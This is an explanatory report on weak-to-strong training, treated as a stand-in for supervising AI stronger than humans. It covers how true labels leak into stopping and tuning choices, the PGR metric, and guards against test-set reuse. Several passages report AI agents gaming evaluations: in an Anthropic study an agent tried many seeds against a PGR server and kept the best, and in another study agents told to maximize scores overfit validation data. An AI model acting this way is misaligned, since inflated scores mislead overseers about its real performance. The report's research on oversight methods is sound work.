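# Choosing Hyperparameters and Stopping Points Without Ground-Truth Labels in Weak-to-Strong Training

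## Weak-to-strong training and the choices that need a score

Weak-to-strong training is an experimental method from AI safety research. A researcher trains a large language model on a smaller, less capable model's answers to a set of questions, mistakes included, to see whether the large model ends up better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI proposed the setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for a problem that is hard to study directly. Developers shape AI systems largely through human judgments of which outputs are good, and this works as long as people can tell. If a system that programs better than they do wrote a million lines of intricate code, human reviewers often could not tell whether the code was safe to run. In the experiment, the small model represents those reviewers and the large model represents the system under review.

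The analogy is flawed because the experimenter has the correct answers and the reviewers in the real situation would not. The experimenter needs these answers to measure how well the large model did, but could also use them to decide how long to train or which of twenty runs to report. To the extent that a good result depends on using the answers this way, people supervising a stronger system could not reproduce it.

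### Three models and a ratio

The procedure starts with pretrained models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not been trained on the task. The experimenter first finetunes (trains further) a small model, the weak supervisor, on examples with true labels, meaning the correct answers. The weak supervisor then predicts answers for new examples, and these predictions, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. Finetuning a large model on the weak labels alone produces the strong student. For comparison, the experimenter also finetunes a second copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do when its training labels are correct. Burns and colleagues ran this procedure on 22 language benchmarks recast as yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on human preferences between chatbot replies.

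They summarize each outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% of the test questions right, the student 81% and the ceiling model 90%. The student recovers 11 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 11/20 = 0.55. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

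Because PGR divides by the gap between floor and ceiling, small changes in accuracy have a large effect on it when the gap is small. In the example, each extra point of student accuracy adds 0.05. With a ceiling of 74%, the same point would add 0.25. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, where they tried to read correct answers from the internals of models they had trained to give wrong ones. On one dataset the floor and the ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the PGR of different methods ranged from −23.80 to 5.38. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on 25 datasets, dropped four of them because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. It therefore matters how people choose hyperparameters and stopping points, since a choice that changes accuracy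 by one point can change the reported PGR by much more.

### Why training needs a held-out score

Training a network involves choices that the training itself does not settle. A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network. The random seed determines the network's arbitrary starting values and the order of the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Each combination of hyperparameters, seed and checkpoint gives a different trained model, called a candidate, and the experimenter has to pick one.

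Performance on the training examples is a poor guide because a network can keep improving on them by learning quirks that do not carry over to new examples. An ordinary project therefore keeps some labeled examples out of training as a validation set. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes early stopping as watching the error on the validation set, stopping when it starts to rise, and keeping the parameters that gave the lowest error. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes this adaptive stopping from two simpler schemes. One trains for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data) and goes back to the checkpoint with the lowest validation error. The other also trains for a fixed number of epochs but keeps the final model. This last scheme does not use a validation score to pick a checkpoint, but someone still has to choose the number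 of epochs.

The test set is a separate pool of labeled examples that plays no part in these choices. When a researcher picks the best of many candidates by their scores on a set of examples, the winner's score will partly reflect luck on those examples, so it is no longer a fair estimate of how the winner will do on others.

All of this assumes that the validation labels are correct. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor can label held-out examples too, but a student that matched those labels perfectly would have the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of 0. Scoring students against these labels tends to favor imitation, in which the student reproduces the supervisor's errors along with its correct answers.

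### Four sets of examples

EleutherAI set out the data for the experiment in four splits:

| Split | Labels it carries | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training set | True | Training the weak supervisor |
| Strong training set | Weak | Training the strong student |
| Validation set | Weak | Stopping the student's training |
| Test set | True | Scoring the finished models |

The strong ceiling also needs true labels for training, but it serves only as a comparison. In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related items, such as questions about the same passage, in the same half. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing.

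The true labels in the first row are consistent with the analogy because they stand for whatever education made the human supervisors as competent as they are. But reusing them to choose among students would give the supervisors a trusted set, a small collection of examples from the task with verified answers. Having such a set may be realistic, but it is an extra assumption that an experimenter should state.

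As reported, the original experiments follow the table. For the language tasks, early stopping of the student's training was based on weak labels on a held-out validation set. The other tasks had no early stopping, and the student trained for a fixed five epochs on chess and one epoch on chatbot preferences.

### Where true labels get in

Even when the data splits are kept separate, true labels can influence training through any decision that someone makes after seeing a score computed from them. In weak-to-strong training, these decisions can include the stopping point, the learning rate, the weight of an extra loss term, the layer, the sign of a probe, the wording of a prompt, the seed, and the method.

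The stopping point is the clearest example of a choice that needs a score. One way to choose it is to evaluate every checkpoint on the true test labels and report the best. Burns and colleagues did this deliberately, called it "cheating", and used it to estimate how much a better stopping rule might improve results.

Learning rates and loss weights are less conspicuous choices, since a paper usually gives them as bare numbers. In the same experiments, the confidence loss is meant to let the student disagree with its supervisor. It trains the student toward a blend of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. The student's own answer gets a weight of up to 0.75 in the largest models and up to 0.5 in the others, values that can't be derived from the weak labels. The rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits the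 data because the experimenters had already used true labels to balance the two classes. For unbalanced data, they recommend computing the proportion from the weak model's predictions.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its output, so using one means choosing which of the network's layers to read. Mallen and colleagues score each layer by the probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. They choose the earliest layer whose margin over 0.5 is at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scores 0.90, they choose the first layer that scores at least 0.88. Applying this rule requires labels only from the easier situation in which they train the probe, not from the harder one where the probe has to work. But they proposed the rule partly because they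 had seen middle layers transfer better than late ones, and they needed true labels from the harder situation to see that.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained probes without labels. They looked for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one, with one of the two clearly more likely. This objective does not change if true and false swap places, so the finished probe sorts the questions into two groups without indicating which group is "yes" (the probe's sign). For their evaluation, they computed the accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure.

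That is only one bit of information per test set, but it can raise the measured accuracy. Most of their test sets had 400 questions. If a probe guessed at random on 400 questions, the higher of its two accuracies would average about 52% instead of 50%. Real probes can gain far more, because a random direction may line up strongly with the answer or strongly against it, and choosing the sign gives high accuracy in either case. Mallen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some probes with random weights score well through this step alone, so they added random probes as a baseline. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) counts the method as semi-supervised because of the flip. Other choices may need labels too. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), a follow-up on the same kind of probe, leaves an unsupervised way of setting its own hyperparameter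 to future work and suggests that a few labeled examples might be enough.

Researchers can often handle prompts and seeds without labels. In their 2022 probe experiments, Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 prompt wordings for each dataset and averaged the results. The accuracy of the baseline that asked the model directly varied across wordings with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so reporting only the best wording would have overstated its accuracy considerably. They also trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest unsupervised loss, which can be computed without labels.

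Agents built at Anthropic handled seeds differently in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues set them to invent better weak-to-strong methods. The researchers removed the training and test labels from the agents' working environment, but the agents could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR back. In an extreme case, using only these scores, an agent tried many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation of models. The researchers write that "essentially our test set is a validation set". One of the project's methods also solves the sign problem cleanly by giving the probe whichever sign agrees with the weak labels on most examples.

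Human researchers also choose methods by score, only more slowly. In their 2023 weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues report that they evaluated against true labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks. Even so, the method they present as best differs from task to task: the confidence loss for language, a chain of intermediate-sized models for chess, and extra training on unlabeled text for the chatbot preferences. A supervisor with a new task and no true labels would not know which of the three to use.

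Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, describe the same problem in choosing a stopping rule. Their evidence comes from a neighboring field, image classifiers trained on deliberately corrupted labels. They compared 16 rules for when to stop training, none of which needs a correct label to run, and ranked the rules by accuracy on correct labels. They tested the top-ranked rule on different seeds and images, but still conceded that "although the selected rule was label-free, the selection procedure was not".

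### Measuring a result and choosing it

It is still fine to score a student on true labels, and the experiment couldn't be done without them. But if someone sees the score and then changes the student, its settings or the method, the labels have been used to choose the model as well as to measure it. Experimenters can check for this by asking whether they would have ended up with the same model if the true labels, apart from those that trained the supervisor, had been unavailable until everything was final.

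A selection rule is a procedure that picks one candidate using stated information. Oracle selection picks the candidate that scores best on true labels, which would be unavailable in the real setting. Weak-label validation picks the candidate that best matches weak labels on examples held out from training. Label-free selection includes any rule that uses no true labels for the target task, even if it uses weak labels or unlabeled examples, so it includes weak-label validation. A rule's selection gap is the test performance of the oracle's pick minus that of the rule's pick.

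With invented numbers for three checkpoints of the student in the earlier example:

| Checkpoint | Agreement with held-out weak labels | True test accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 79% | 0.45 |
| Middle | 80% | 81% | 0.55 |
| Late | 84% | 77% | 0.35 |

Oracle selection yields the middle checkpoint, and weak-label validation yields the late one. The selection gap is 4 points of accuracy, or 0.20 of PGR, even though both checkpoints come from the same training run.

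Other fields use different terms for these ideas. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) calls the gap "regret" and measures it in error instead of accuracy. *AgentSSL* (2026) calls it unsupervised model selection when statistics of a model's predictions or internal representations replace a labeled validation score, and active model selection when there is a budget for labeling a few examples. In domain adaptation, a model has labeled data from one source and must work on unlabeled data from another. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) allows labels from the source when choosing a model for the target. Baygorrea and Gomes define "label-free" more strictly than this report does, allowing a rule to use the noisy training labels but no held-out data, which excludes weak-label validation.

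## How much of the reported gain depends on true labels

In the 2023 paper that introduced weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues measured how much true labels help in choosing when to stop training. They scored students on the true test labels throughout training, which let them compare the checkpoint with the best true accuracy, which oracle selection would pick, against the last checkpoint and, on the language tasks, the one that weak-label validation picks. These checkpoints all come from the same training run, so any difference in accuracy is due only to the choice of checkpoint. There seems to be no newer measurement of this kind for weak-to-strong training as of December 2026, so the figures describe OpenAI's models of 2023, and current models may behave differently.

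### What the best stopping point added

On the language tasks, PGR was about 15 points (0.15) higher at the best checkpoint than at the last one, and about 10 points higher than at the checkpoint that weak-label validation picked. Both numbers are medians over these tasks and all pairs of supervisor and student. They suggest that weak-label validation captured roughly 5 of the 15 available points, though subtracting medians gives only an approximation.

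When the task was predicting human preferences between chatbot replies, the best checkpoint recovered about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap than the last checkpoint. Plain training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, so 5 more points would raise the result by about half.

| Tasks | Training | Compared with | Gain in PGR from stopping on true labels |
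|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Plain | Last checkpoint | About 15 points |
| Language | Plain | Weak-label validation | About 10 points |
| Language, large gaps between the models | Plain | Weak-label validation | About 15 points |
| Language, large gaps between the models | Confidence loss | Weak-label validation | About 5 points |
| Chatbot preferences | Plain | Last checkpoint | About 5 points |

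Stopping early helps more when the student is much larger than the supervisor. When the two models were close in size, the student's true accuracy on the chatbot preferences typically rose until the end of training, so stopping early helped little. When they were far apart, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning to predict the supervisor, including its mistakes. It had seen each example at most once, so this differed from the usual overfitting, in which a network memorizes examples it has seen many times. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, plain training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. The stopping point therefore seems to matter most in the cases closest to the real problem, where the system is far more capable than the people supervising it.

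The effect of oracle stopping also depends on the kind of mistakes in the weak labels. A further experiment used several sets of artificial weak labels with the same error rate but with errors in different places. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, students picked them up much faster than they picked up a real weak supervisor's errors. So subtracting 10 points from other people's results is not a reliable way to correct for oracle stopping.

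The measurement probably slightly overestimates the value of choosing the stopping point with true labels, because the best of many noisy test scores is partly due to luck. But it probably underestimates the total value of true labels, since it covers only the choice of checkpoint. Using true labels to choose the learning rate and seed as well would add candidates without removing any of the existing checkpoints, so the best score could not be lower.

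Burns and colleagues say that stopping on true labels is not a valid method, and their main language results do not include the extra 10 points. One of their results for chatbot preferences does benefit from true labels. They first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without showing which reply people preferred, then trained it on weak labels and used true labels to choose when to stop. This gave a PGR of 30–40%, which they describe as competitive with the other tasks. If the gains from the conversation training and from stopping on true labels add, the PGR would be about 5 points lower without the true labels.

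### Why the confidence loss might narrow the gap

For large gaps between the models, the confidence loss reduced the advantage of true-label stopping over weak-label stopping from about 15 points to about 5. The loss trains the student toward this target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own rounded answer

The weak label is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes", and the rounded answer is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The weight α starts at 0 and increases steadily to its maximum over the first fifth of training.

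Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes". The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, and the student gives it 0.80, which rounds to 1. Plain training pulls the student from 0.80 toward 0.20. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60. With α at 0.75, it is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, which equals the student's current probability, so training no longer pulls it down. When α is above 0.5, the target is always on the student's side of 0.5, whatever probability the supervisor gives.

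This would explain the narrower gap. In plain training, when the student is much stronger than its supervisor, the later steps tend to teach it the supervisor's errors. If the loss reduces this effect, accuracy falls less after its peak, so using true labels to stop at the peak improves accuracy less. Burns and colleagues also found that the loss lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

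The same mechanism also preserves the student's mistakes. If the supervisor is right and the student is wrong, the target still favors the student's answer. The loss can therefore help only if the student is mostly right when the two disagree by the time α has grown, which is presumably why α starts at 0. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training.

Part of the narrowing may also occur because the confidence loss leaves less room for improvement. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR was about 25% with plain training and nearly 80% with the confidence loss, which leaves about 75 points to the ceiling in the first case and just over 20 in the second. Perfect stopping would probably add less to any method that already works this well.

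The loss also has its own settings, including the maximum of α, the length of the warm-up and the proportion of answers to round to "yes". If someone chooses these with true labels, the student's training objective depends more on those labels, even though its stopping point depends less on them.

### Where the other settings came from

Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while scoring their methods on true labels. According to an appendix, they tuned hyperparameters on 8 of the 22 language datasets and only on smaller models. For the other 14 datasets, true labels could affect the hyperparameters only indirectly, through tuning on other tasks. This safeguard helps, but the medians they report cover all 22 datasets, including the 8 used for tuning. The safeguard is weaker for chess and chatbot preferences, which had one dataset each and so no second task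 to hold out.

The appendices on the three main kinds of task list the number of epochs and the batch size (the number of examples the network processes before each weight update), but no learning rate. They also leave out the comparison used to choose the maximum values of α, and it is unclear how tuning on smaller models led to a different value for the largest ones. In a side experiment on images, one student trained for 20 epochs and another for 5, again with no stated reason.

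The paper gives more detail about the rule that rounds half of each batch to "yes". The rule made little difference for most datasets and model pairs, but it helped significantly in a few cases. A supervisor who had to estimate the share of "yes" answers from weak labels might lose some of that benefit.

### A replication that stopped on weak labels

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with publicly available models, using Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. They trained for three epochs with the same learning rates on every dataset and used weak-label validation to choose the checkpoint. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for a difference. This is good evidence that weak-to-strong gains do not require true labels for stopping. EleutherAI did not report the best checkpoint by true labels, so the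 size of any further gain from using them is unknown.

Most of their attempts to improve on the basic recipe failed. The confidence loss came closest, beating plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the evidence that its average effect was positive is weak (p = 0.135). They estimate that the original experiments also show little benefit from the loss at these model sizes. Two other changes to the loss did not help consistently, and neither did training a fresh copy of the model on a student's own answers.

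They trained probes on the student's activations and used them to answer the questions directly, to discard suspicious weak labels, and to write new labels. All three uses did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. They then varied the layer and the probes' settings, compared the results on true labels, and found no combination that was clearly better. Searching with true labels would normally make a method look better than it is, so the poor results are stronger evidence against the probes.

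Because the results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI argue that people supervising a stronger system would need a validation signal more reliable than ordinary human judgment. They write that someone has to verify that a student has generalized well, even if it has.

### What more recent papers tuned on

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the supervisor answers each math question ten times, and only the questions where its most common answer appears often enough are kept. A first student learns from these and then answers the discarded questions. Its answers are filtered in the same way and added to the training data for a final student. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether a weak label is correct, and keeps the labels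 with the highest scores. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains the strong model to predict whether it knows an answer. When it predicts that it does, its own answer replaces the weak label.

The other two papers focus less on new methods. The experiments in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) use models saved at many points during pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) is a mathematical analysis with experiments on synthetic data.

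| Source | Tasks | What decided the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Language, chess, chatbot preferences | Weak labels for stopping on language tasks; fixed epochs elsewhere; tuning on 8 language datasets for the methods |
| EleutherAI | Language | Weak labels for stopping; the same learning rates on every dataset |
| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | Synthetic data | A fixed learning rate |
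| Shi and colleagues | Math | Fixed epochs and learning rate; the filter threshold with the best test score |
| *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Preferences for harmless and helpful replies | One epoch for every model, following Burns and colleagues |
| Lang and colleagues | Language | Defaults from OpenAI's published code; one set of values for the new method in all experiments |
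| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions, math, chess | True labels for the number of training examples, except in chess; for chess, the best of three ways of generating moves |

Copying settings from earlier work avoids tuning on the new task's true labels, but the settings may not suit that task. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains for one epoch to limit overfitting. Yet on chatbot preferences, a similar task, Burns and colleagues saw accuracy fall within the first epoch when the gap between the weak and strong models was large.

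*From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that, with abundant data, there is an early point in training at which the student fits all correctly labeled examples and generalizes beyond its supervisor. But the bound on when this happens depends on properties of the data that someone with only weak labels would not know, so they could not use it directly to choose when to stop. The analysis also indicates that early stopping is not strictly necessary when the amount of data is finite.

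Uzunoğlu and colleagues openly use true labels to set the number of training examples, so that they can compare all selection methods on the same amount of data. For the multiple-choice tasks, they count how many weak labels are correct and train on that many examples, up to 2,000. For math, they reduce the count to allow for errors in the filter. Their filter does not use true labels from these tasks to decide which examples to keep, but the random baseline for math uses them to decide how many examples to take from each level of difficulty.

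Still, the shared number probably helps some methods more than others. A random sample has about the same proportion of correct labels whatever its size, but a method that ranks labels well benefits from knowing roughly where in its ranking the correct ones run out. This information helps little where the limit of 2,000 applies. For real use, the paper suggests choosing the number with a small trusted set or a rule that needs no labels.

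### Whether the gains survive honest tuning

The basic gain, a student doing better than its supervisor, doesn't seem to depend on true labels. It appeared in both the original language experiments and EleutherAI's replication, both of which used weak labels to decide when to stop training. Lang and colleagues also found it with default settings. Plain training gave a positive PGR on all three of their datasets with both supervisors, although it ranged from 4% to 46%.

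Larger gains from newer methods can also survive. Shi and colleagues report the peak PGR over several filter thresholds without describing a separate validation set, which makes the result look fragile. Their own numbers suggest otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, their Llama 3 student reached 75.2% accuracy with plain training, a PGR of about 7%. With the full method, it reached these accuracies:

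| Filter threshold in the first stage | Final accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.89% | About 110% |
| 60% | 81.50% | About 121% |
| 70% | 81.19% | About 115% |
| 80% | 80.74% | About 107% |

A PGR above 100% means the student did better than the model trained on true labels. Shi and colleagues give the PGR only for the best threshold. The other values are calculated from the accuracies, using the gap of only about 5.6 points between the supervisor and the ceiling that their results imply. Reporting the best threshold adds about 8 points of PGR compared with reporting the average of the four, and about 14 compared with reporting the worst. Even the worst threshold improves on plain training by about 100 points of PGR. With 1,319 test questions, the differences between thresholds could be mostly chance.

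This covers only one setting, on one benchmark. Shi and colleagues write that the best thresholds vary significantly across tasks, and they leave choosing them automatically to future work. They also added a worked example to the supervisor's prompt for Llama 3 after it performed worse than they expected. None of these experiments tests what would happen if researchers developed a method from start to finish without seeing a true label for any task.

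### Whether the rankings of methods survive

Tuning without true labels may change how the methods rank, even if every method still beats its supervisor. A supervisor needs that ranking to choose a method, and small differences can reverse it.

Stopping on true labels helps some methods more than others. For the most extreme pair of models, median PGR was about 25% with plain training and 80% with the confidence loss. For large gaps between models, Burns and colleagues found that stopping on true labels added 15 points for plain training and 5 for the confidence loss. Adding these gains would give roughly 40% and 85%, reducing the confidence loss's lead from 55 points to 45. Stopping on true labels provides some of the benefit that the loss is meant to provide, so a comparison that relies on it would make the loss look less useful than it is. If two methods were only a few points apart, the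 same effect could change which one ranks first.

In Shi and colleagues' GSM8K results, the final Llama 3 student beats the best first-stage student at all four thresholds, so the improvement does not depend on which one a supervisor picks. The threshold did matter when they tried a third round of labeling and training with DeepSeek models. They tested three thresholds on 500 problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. Two of the students solved two and three fewer problems than the second-round student, and one solved three more. On GSM8K, too, only one of the three thresholds improved on the second round. Someone who picks the threshold on the test set would therefore conclude that a third round helps, while someone who has to guess it would more likely get no improvement.

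In the comparisons by Lang and colleagues, the ranking of methods changes with the supervisor, even though the settings of their own method stay fixed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the confidence loss did worse than plain training when GPT-2 was the supervisor (a PGR of −11% against 4%) but better when Qwen-1.8B was (33% against 18%). Without true labels, it would be hard to tell whether the confidence loss was helping or hurting.

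Their method came first on BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor, at 83.39% accuracy, just ahead of the best competing loss at 83.33%. They used ARC, a dataset of science questions, to teach the strong model to recognize what it knows. When they replaced ARC with two other datasets in turn, accuracy was 83.20% and 82.99%, still well above plain training at 80.85% but too low to come first. There is no sign that they chose ARC for its test scores, since one of the alternatives did slightly better on another task.

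Whether true labels outperform weak ones can also depend on the number of training examples. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared a student trained on weak labels that had passed their filter with one trained on the same number of true labels. At 4 billion parameters, the student trained on filtered weak labels was slightly more accurate with 10,000 examples (30.2% against 28.4%) but clearly less accurate with 25,000 (33.5% against 38.7%).

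Researchers also rarely tune competing methods equally well. Burns and colleagues report little or no consistent benefit from many techniques, including stronger regularization, averaging a model's weights over training, and a loss designed for noisy labels. But they say they did not tune each one optimally and that some might still work. A method may come last in such a comparison because it received less tuning.

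The clearest case of a trend that depends on the selection rule comes from another field. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) studies models that recognize what people are doing from their phones' sensors and have to work on data from a new source. It compares the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the new data (oracle selection) with the one that did best on validation data from the original sources. As more techniques for improving generalization were combined, the oracle-selected checkpoint kept getting better, while the one selected on validation data stopped improving or got worse. A researcher using oracle selection would conclude that every added technique helps, but someone choosing a checkpoint without labels from the new source would not get that benefit.

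That experiment used correct validation labels from different data. Weak labels come from the right task but are partly wrong, so the result may not apply to weak-to-strong training. Researchers could test this by ranking the same methods twice, once with oracle selection and once with weak-label validation, and comparing the two orders. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

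## Scoring many runs on the same test set

A researcher can overfit a test set without seeing any of its labels. Suppose a student scores 80.6% on the test set with one learning rate and 81.8% with a higher one, and the researcher keeps the higher rate. The researcher saw only how many answers were right, but that count comes from the test labels, so the choice of learning rate now depends on them. After ten more decisions like this, the researcher is using the test set as a validation set.

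Choosing the run with the best test score affects the reported PGR in two ways. Part of that run's score is luck on those particular questions and would disappear on new ones. The rest may be a real improvement, but true labels helped to find it.

### How much the best score overstates

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 75%, and a researcher scores each of them on 500 test questions. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is:

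√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.0194, or about 1.9 points

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors too high, or 3.6 points. The researcher would therefore report about 78.6% for a candidate that is no better than the others. If the supervisor gets 65% and the ceiling model 85%, the true PGR is 0.50 and the reported PGR is 0.68, a difference of 0.18 due to luck.

The same calculation for other numbers of candidates and questions gives these overstatements, with the effect on PGR in parentheses:

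| Equally good candidates | 500 test questions | 5,000 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points (0.11) | 0.7 points (0.04) |
| 20 | 3.6 points (0.18) | 1.1 points (0.06) |
| 100 | 4.9 points (0.24) | 1.5 points (0.08) |

Real candidates usually differ in quality. If the true accuracies of the 20 candidates had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score on 500 questions would be about 5.2 points above the candidates' average accuracy. About 2.5 points of that would be luck, and 2.7 would be a real gain in accuracy. Scoring the winner on new questions would remove the luck. The real gain, about 0.13 of PGR, would remain, even though the researcher needed true labels to get it.

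These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent, which is unrealistic because they all answer the same questions. If the test set happens to contain many easy questions, every score goes up, which doesn't help any one candidate win. Only the luck that differs between candidates makes the best score misleading.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this overlap in 66 image classifiers with an average accuracy of 75.6%. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. For candidates with 75% accuracy, 85% agreement means a correlation of 0.6 between their errors:

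1 − 0.15 / (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.6

Multiplying the overstatement by √(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.63 reduces it from 3.6 points to 2.3, or from 0.18 of PGR to 0.11. Mania and colleagues also found high agreement among networks from a single hyperparameter search. Students that share a pretrained model and the same weak labels are probably very similar too. If they agreed on 95% of questions, the overstatement would be about 1.3 points, or 0.07 of PGR.

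### Protecting held-out data from repeated use

The calculation also assumes that the researcher fixed all 20 candidates before seeing any scores. When each score guides the next attempt, the error can grow much faster. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set. They had used the held-out set only to check individual features, but this favored features that matched its labels by chance, and the classifier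 combined many of these weak chance correlations.

Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the researcher's access to the held-out set. For each model, it compares the score on the training set with the score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the researcher learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores. This protects every answer it gives from overfitting, up to a stated error, and it can answer a very large number of queries as long as few of them require a noisy score. On the random data, it prevented the false 63% score.

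Thresholdout would need some adapting for weak-to-strong training. The student's training labels come from the supervisor, so its training score measures agreement with weak labels. That score could differ from the student's true accuracy by many points without any overfitting to the held-out set, and each such difference would use up some of Thresholdout's budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from somewhere other than the training set. A second set with true labels would work, but someone would have to provide it.

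*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so teams can't exploit small random differences. This keeps the best score on the leaderboard reliable, but doesn't give an accurate score for every submission.

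With ordinary score reporting, the error in the best score grows in the worst case with the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder, the bound on the error grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. Competitors may not come close to the worst case, though. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original.

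Thresholdout and the Ladder make scores more trustworthy, but the choice of model still depends on true labels. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. Some agents saw a numerical validation score for each model, while others learned only whether it had beaten the previous best. The agents with this one-bit feedback did as well or slightly better on a separate holdout set. One bit per attempt limits overfitting and was still enough to guide the agents to good models, but people supervising a stronger system would not have even that bit.

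The same experiment suggests that luck is often a smaller problem than the theory allows. Validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight tasks, even after up to several hundred attempts. Overfitting became common only when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 models from these runs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. But all eight validation sets in the main experiment had at least 5,000 items, and the results were ordinary scores rather than PGRs. Luck would matter more with a smaller test set and a PGR that magnifies small differences.

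A common safeguard is to use separate data for each stage. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built agents for machine learning competitions. The agents use one labeled set to guide the search and another to pick the final model, and they use the competition's test set for neither. The paper cites an earlier finding that choosing the final submission by its test score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That increase combines luck with real improvement, because the same scores were used to choose the submissions and to grade them. Separate sets would remove the luck, but in weak-to-strong training all of them would still need true labels.

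### Anthropic's automated study

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the largest search of this kind in weak-to-strong training, using AI agents as the researchers. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. They chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the supervisor was better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. In each of the three tasks, the model judges either which of two chatbot replies is better or whether a solution is correct. Each task has one test set that resembles the training data and another that differs from it.

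| Task | Training and ordinary test data | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Checking math answers | Questions from DAPO-Math-17K | Questions from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 |
| Checking code | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on chat preferences. One method trained the student on all the weak labels, and another used only the confident ones. A third started from the strong model's own answers, and the fourth trained the strong model to write critiques that helped the supervisor judge. The best PGR was 0.23.

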